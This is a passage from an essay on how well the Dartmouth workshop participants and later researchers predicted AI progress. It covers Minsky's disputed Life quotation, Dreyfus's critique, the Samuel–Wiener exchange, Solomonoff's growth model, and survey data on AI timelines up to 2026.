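Minsky's dates were looser. In 1961, at 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so, though the "may" makes it hard to call him wrong. In 1967 he was more definite, saying he was "convinced" that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by some point between 1992 and 1997, and it clearly had not. The prediction would be defensible as a description of 2026, in which case it missed its deadline by about as long as the chess prediction did.

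John Pierce of Bell Laboratories was skeptical of such views. At a panel discussion in 1961, he described the limits of the programs of the time. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, but thought it possible. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

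### The disputed quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast attributed to any participant appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. In an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years", and that it would reach genius level a few months later.

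There is some reason to believe Darrach, since he gave the words as a direct quotation and Minsky was a known optimist. Darrach also wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, many of whom found it somewhat wishful and said "give us 15 years".

The evidence against the quotation's authenticity is stronger. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI, by Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck, which report that Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he still called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that the team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach, because they were changing computers at the time, yet Darrach described it hurrying from office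 to office. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without guidance, though according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

The quotation is too doubtful to attribute to Minsky, although a careless reporter can still quote someone correctly and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of his rebuttal. Minsky denied the quotation when the article appeared, before the forecast could be proved wrong, and three to eight years is far shorter than the generation he had allowed in 1967. The 1967 sentence is enough to show that he was too optimistic.

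### Participants who expected slower progress

Minsky later said that around 1970 he had believed in McCarthy's "realism", the view that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest version of McCarthy's remark that Muehlhauser found dates from 1977, when McCarthy said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". That range, 1982 to 2477, is very hard to prove wrong, but it follows from his premise, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough. He may have been more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, though this is Moravec's description, not McCarthy's own forecast.

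Rochester and Bigelow had been cautious from the start, Rochester in his part of the proposal and Bigelow in the August 1956 discussion that Solomonoff recorded.

Shannon left the fullest record of a moderate view. At the 1961 panel he described a chart on which a friend had arranged computer scientists, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought them close to thinking. The friend had put Shannon "a little left of center", on the more hopeful side. Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, but said that the imitation might be very slow and that someone would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He had signed the Dartmouth conjecture, which assumed that such descriptions were possible in principle, but now stressed how far away they were in practice. He suspected that pattern recognition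 and translation would need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single part had an easily described job.

In 1963 he predicted "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from neuron nets in that time unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. He thought that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future" and might never arise. His forecast for neuron nets held up well, since their great successes came long after 1983. His type of machine also resembles a modern neural network, although engineers run these networks on digital computers.

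### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was not at Dartmouth, was the first to check Simon's predictions at length. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), his paper for the RAND Corporation, quoted all four predictions and suggested that researchers meet in November 1967 to compare their vision with reality.

Dreyfus found that early success with easy cases was followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned how complicated language is. Reports of success could also be exaggerated. Ashby, one of the Dartmouth visitors, had praised Gelernter's geometry program for a proof about isosceles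 triangles that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around the year 300.

His explanation was that people do not solve such problems by searching through possibilities. A chess player in one of Simon's own transcripts notices that a rook is undefended before working through moves one by one. Dreyfus argued that the player's awareness of the whole board, on the "fringes of consciousness", had drawn attention to the rook, without an examination of every piece. People can also pick out what is essential in a problem, and can leave a word or a situation ambiguous until they need to be more precise. Researchers assumed that the mind must be performing rapid unconscious searches, but Dreyfus thought they had no evidence for this. Without that assumption, success on easy cases gave no reason to expect success on hard ones.

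Dreyfus then argued that machines were limited in areas where nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A machine that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that excluded some in advance would sometimes miss what mattered. He concluded that progress in such areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only prototype.

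Dreyfus was right that AI would progress more slowly than predicted, and largely right about why. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his work "very prescient" and regret that its hostile tone kept it from doing more good. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but came away impressed by Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT was not impressed. A chapter of his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is headed "Liars?" and considers whether Simon had hidden the difficulties.

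But Dreyfus underestimated what computers could do. He wrote that because chess programs must ignore some moves, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He conceded that for chess this was only a practical objection, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. His larger mistake was to treat a limit on explicit rules as a limit on digital computers. Ordinary digital hardware now runs neural networks that translate, recognize images and handle ambiguous sentences, and nobody had to list the relevant facts for them. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of symbolic AI. The argument is much more defensible if it covers only those methods, but then little follows from it about how far AI in general could go.

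### Samuel against Wiener

Participants wrote much less about danger than about when advances would come. The main early exchange about danger began when Norbert Wiener, who was not at the workshop, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its own evaluation of positions and beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. IBM had developed such machines, and the description fits Samuel's program.

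Wiener argued that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but that if it acted faster than they could follow, their criticism would come too late. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might likewise sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points, if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener did not claim that these machines had wills of their own.

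Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. To think otherwise, he wrote, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

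This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks that machines have wills, but it does not address Wiener's argument. The bottle factory follows its owner's instructions exactly. Wiener saw the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions, which a program derives from its instructions, because the programmer may not foresee them. Samuel's own program illustrated this, since he had written the rules by which it learned but could not predict its moves well enough to beat it. He did not change his mind, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". That was a fair judgment of the computers of the intervening twenty years, but Wiener had expected the danger to grow as machines became more capable, and the period offered little evidence on that question.

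### Solomonoff's time scale

Ray Solomonoff made the most detailed forecast of any participant. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted the Dartmouth summer as milestone A and listed six more:

- B: a general theory of problem solving.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and store the content in a form it can use.
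- E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields for which people designed it.
- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- G: a machine with many times that capacity.

He thought B was the bottleneck and might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, more probably 2 to 25. C and D could follow in as little as five or ten years, E a few years later, and F not much more than ten years after E. His more probable range for B puts C and D between about 1992 and 2020.

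The step from F to G rests on a feedback loop. Computing power per dollar had been doubling about every four years, thanks to human researchers. If machines can do that research, cheaper computing buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start. R is annual spending, where R = 1 would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the entire human community. Then:

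dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which gives the familiar four-year doubling as long as c stays at 1. Together the equations imply that x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and therefore:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, it grows at a rate proportional to its square. Each doubling then takes about half as long as the one before, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so with a hundredth of the budget it takes less than five times as long. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

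To work out calendar dates, he guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later, in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on means R = 0.1 and puts the infinity in about 2036. He did not take the infinity literally. Such results usually show that the equations have broken down. He identified the critical assumption as the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially. A lower limit on that cost would remove the infinity. He did think capacity would probably grow a hundredfold within the eleven years, which would be milestone G. In an afterthought, he wrote that he might have set the price of brain-equivalent hardware too low by a factor of 3 to 10. He added that he had probably overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the community by at least as much, since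 the parts of one large machine communicate far better than scientists do.

Programs that can read almost any English text arrived in the early 2020s, near the late end of his range for D. He was right that machines would have to learn the language, because it has too many shades of meaning to program by hand. They learned it without the general theory he expected to come first, although he had allowed that something "superficially" like E might be possible without one. It is too early to judge the growth equations.

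Solomonoff worried mainly about how people would cope with rapid technological change. He asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, from relativity and the automobile to fusion bombs and lasers, arriving in a single year. Society had had decades to decide how to use nuclear energy and, in his view, had done badly. He thought intelligent machines might help by explaining each new technology, and that people would be foolish to use one the machines could not make intelligible. The machines could also predict the results of social policies. But announcing a prediction can change the outcome, so several different predictions might each come true if announced, and someone would have to choose among them. He suggested giving the machine ethical guidelines for that choice or leaving it to a human intermediary. He did not discuss whether the machines might pursue aims of their own.

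## How later writers have used the workshop in arguments about AI forecasting

In July 2006, Dartmouth marked the workshop's fiftieth anniversary with a three-day conference, AI@50. McCarthy, Minsky, Selfridge, More and Ray Solomonoff came back for it. The audience answered 39 multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organizers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

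One question turned the conjecture into a matter of timing. Voters chose the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence":

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

The 1955 conjecture concerns what is possible in principle, so the first four answers are all compatible with it. Even "never" may be compatible with it, since a voter might have thought the task possible but too hard for anyone to finish. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, many of the voters were probably college students, and some may have thought the question was partly about machine consciousness.

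Another result from the same day suggests that the wording did affect the vote. Only 15 of 110 voters thought that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. If those 110 were all among the 123 who answered the first question, at least 22 of the 50 who voted "never" on that question expected people to gain this understanding eventually, and presumably objected to the word "every".

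The least popular answer, 11 to 25 years, received three votes. It covers 2017 to 2031, and with about five years left, it looks considerably more reasonable than one would expect from so few votes.

### The 2014 case study

Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal as a forecast. They sort predictions about AI into timelines, scenarios, plans and general claims about the field, and they class the proposal as a plan, meaning a prediction that anyone who carries it out will reach a particular goal. They think the organizers relied on expert judgment and on the outside view, which means inferring how a case will go from similar cases in the past. The four men were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and then improving it, and artificial intelligence looked like another problem of that kind.

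The study opens with a warning about hindsight and tries to judge the organizers by what they could have known in 1955. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people. Nobody had yet noticed that seeing and talking, which people find easy, would be harder for machines than advanced mathematics. On this basis, the study does not find the full proposal excessively optimistic. It credits the organizers with breaking the problem into parts and understanding why exhaustive search fails.

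Armstrong and colleagues also identify grounds for doubt that were available at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 had a memory of 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. But Armstrong and colleagues think the project would have seemed ideal if the organizers had shown more humility and added more qualifiers.

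They then judge the predictions "very wrong". They write that all the tasks were much harder than the organizers had claimed, and that nobody had completed them "even today".

This verdict does not fit the proposal's opening paragraph, which the study quotes in full. In it, the organizers forecast a significant advance on one or more of the tasks, but did not claim that the tasks were easy or that anyone would complete them. A task can remain unfinished sixty years after a significant advance. Elsewhere in the paper, Armstrong and colleagues advise anyone extracting a testable prediction from a text against strengthening or weakening it, but here they strengthened it. They also overlooked a qualifier of the kind they wanted, Rochester's admission that he could not say how many "years or generations" his problem would take.

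Their own classification suggests a better way to judge the forecast, which depended on a selected group working together for a summer. That did not happen, so the workshop never properly tested the plan. This is a weak defense of the organizers, because they set the condition themselves and expected to meet it. As McCarthy later admitted, they were too hopeful about what ten busy men could do in two months, which is a very different mistake from giving a wrong date for human-level AI.

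The study's general lesson still holds despite these objections. The organizers had an everyday understanding of ideas such as language and abstraction, and because they could capture a little of it in a formal model, it seemed likely that they could capture the rest. The same mistake helps to explain Simon's forecasts, which did have dates.

### The four aims in December 2026

The words "even today" referred to 2014, and they are now out of date for at least two of the four aims.

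Machines can use language well enough that people rely on them for professional work. They converse, translate and write at length in ordinary English, though they make errors. Three language models did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report about predicting human-level AI, while people directed, checked and revised their work.

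The second aim was for machines to solve kinds of problems that only people could solve in 1955. Machines have since played championship chess, written programs and proved difficult theorems.

The aim of having machines form abstractions and concepts has been at least partly achieved, though it is harder to assess because the organizers did not say what would count as success. Neural networks learn categories from raw images and text without anyone listing the relevant features, which is close to what the proposal's sixth topic described. But they can fail on questions that people find easy, and researchers disagree about how closely the networks' concepts resemble human ones.

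Self-improving machines already exist, in a modest sense. Samuel's checkers program improved its own play in the 1950s. The Dartmouth proposal described the more ambitious idea of a machine that works on making itself better. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research behind their successors, though people still choose the goals and decide what to build. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research.

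These successes support the conjecture, but researchers achieved them by a different method from the one it suggests. The organizers expected people to describe each feature of intelligence precisely and then program a machine from the description. Engineers instead trained networks on examples. One could call the numbers in a trained network an exact description of, say, how to translate French, but nobody wrote or fully understands them.

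The proposal's claim about hardware has held up less well than its aims. The organizers acknowledged that machines might lack capacity, but they wrongly thought that a lack of good programs was the bigger obstacle. A list of 10,000 five-letter words, at five bits a letter, takes 250,000 bits, more than three times the memory of an IBM 701. A modern model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would fill the memories of about a hundred million such machines. Every approach that has achieved the first aim has needed vastly more computing power than existed in 1955, although better ideas were also necessary and somebody may yet find a method that needs far less.

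### What recent writers make of 1956

Journalists and scholars often attribute more to the proposal than it contains. Hertog's magazine article, for example, turned Minsky's modest research plan into McCarthy's optimism about a thinking machine. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a skeptical review of popular claims about AI, Rehak (2025) says the proposal described computer intelligence as performing "any task that had previously been exclusive to humans". The organizers wrote of finding out how to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", which is a research aim and does not cover every human task. Rehak may have been thinking of the conjecture, which does cover every feature of intelligence, but only in principle.

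Rehak also writes that stories of an imminent revolution have accompanied AI from the beginning. Simon's 1957 speech is good evidence for this, but the proposal is not. Müller and Bostrom correctly place the promises after the proposal. They quote its conjecture and then say that the field "moved swiftly from this vision to grand promises" of human-level AI within a few decades.

Rehak argues more convincingly that people keep changing the milestones for general intelligence, from beating the world chess champion to generating text. This makes old forecasts hard to score and can make a skeptic's position hard to refute. Rehak also considers every existing system, including language models, to be built for a specific domain. That view is hard to defend in 2026, when people use a single model to write software, translate and work on open problems in mathematics.

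Enthusiasts tend to present 1956 as the start of a success story. The anniversary editorial *Seventy years of AI* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2026) traces a path from "a bold hypothesis about machine simulation of intelligence" to systems that generate scientific hypotheses on their own. "Hypothesis" is a more accurate word for the conjecture than "prediction". The conjecture contained no dates, so its success is not evidence that anyone can predict them.

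Dartmouth held another anniversary conference, AI at 70, from 29 to 31 October 2026, again with some funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. The announcement, Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, describes the founding question of 1956 as whether machines can solve problems once reserved for human minds. The 1956 organizers had assumed that machines could, and wanted to find out how. The 2026 conference addressed what people should do now, including where AI improves human judgment, where AI should never replace it, and who is accountable when AI fails. Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) describes sessions on topics including national security and teaching. At AI@50, twenty years earlier, most of the audience had thought the full simulation of intelligence was more than fifty years away or would never happen, whereas the organizers of AI at 70 were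 planning for its consequences.

### The pooled forecasts

A few famous sentences are a poor basis for judging a whole field's forecasting, so researchers have also collected large numbers of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median date. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014.

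*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", which apparently meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's use of expert opinion, but it had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The "expert authority" column marked 62 predictions, exactly the number the comparison attributed to experts, and the comparison attributed the other 33 to non-experts. As a result, several people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert.

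Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown. It separates researchers who aim directly at artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
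| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, so the average depends heavily on who is asked, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table does not show which group forecasts better, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

Muehlhauser found that a version of this collection drew mostly on three sources. Of its 65 forecasts, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the total. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the collectors found only three forecasts, two of them by Moravec. There is therefore little evidence from those two decades for the familiar joke that AI has always been twenty years away.

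His reading of the field's history supports the same conclusion. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people commonly exaggerate how extreme some of the best-known predictions were. Most early AI publications did not predict how fast the field would move, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. By the mid-1970s most researchers in the field had learned to be careful. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. Senior researchers warned at the time against overselling them.

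The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought comes from a survey that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. In the previous year, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field had estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (Müller and Bostrom give lower percentages, but theirs add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Read that way, they nearly match.)

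The fifty years ended in 2022, before any machine could do the full range of human intellectual work. More than half of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, but the largest group chose the most cautious answer and was right. Michie's respondents were less complacent about risk than Samuel. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

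### Should old errors count against new forecasts?

Muehlhauser began his study because he had encountered the argument that AI has been prone to hype, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic. The Dartmouth proposal gives this argument almost no support, since it contains no date for human-level AI. Simon's and Minsky's overly optimistic predictions do support it, as do those of the mathematician I. J. Good, who was not at the workshop. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive advance in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. But these three men are a small and unusually quotable sample, and Michie's survey suggests that many of their colleagues were more cautious.

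Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that specialists had expected computers to need at least another ten years to reach grandmaster level. When Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

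Errors in both directions are a reason to widen one's range of dates, not just to move it later. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on Dartmouth. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone predicting human-level AI faces a unique event and may wait decades to find out.

Short AGI forecasts would still matter even if AGI took several times longer than predicted. Simon allowed ten years for a computer to become chess champion, and it took about forty. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, report that some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years. Multiplying those figures by four gives dates from 2030 to 2042. One chess prediction is no basis for a general correction, but the analogy with early AI predictions provides little reassurance even if one accepts it.

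A more fundamental reply is that the old and new forecasts have different grounds. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress that needs insight from progress that needs "grind", meaning steady work and resources. People can often predict grind quite well, but nobody knows when an insight will come. In 1955 the organizers thought they lacked ideas for programs, and Simon based his forecasts on a handful of early programs. Many current forecasters instead extrapolate from computing power and investment, and Sarma and colleagues think these trends are informative. If more computing power and engineering are enough to achieve what current forecasters predict, the failure of forecasts that depended on undiscovered ideas gives little reason to doubt the new ones.

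Forecasters now disagree about whether these will be enough. Sarma et al. note that even colleagues who share a background and have the same evidence often differ widely about timelines and risk. They also point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose methods work. The new forecasts therefore have no record of success yet, but skeptics cannot dismiss them by citing the 1950s. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116.
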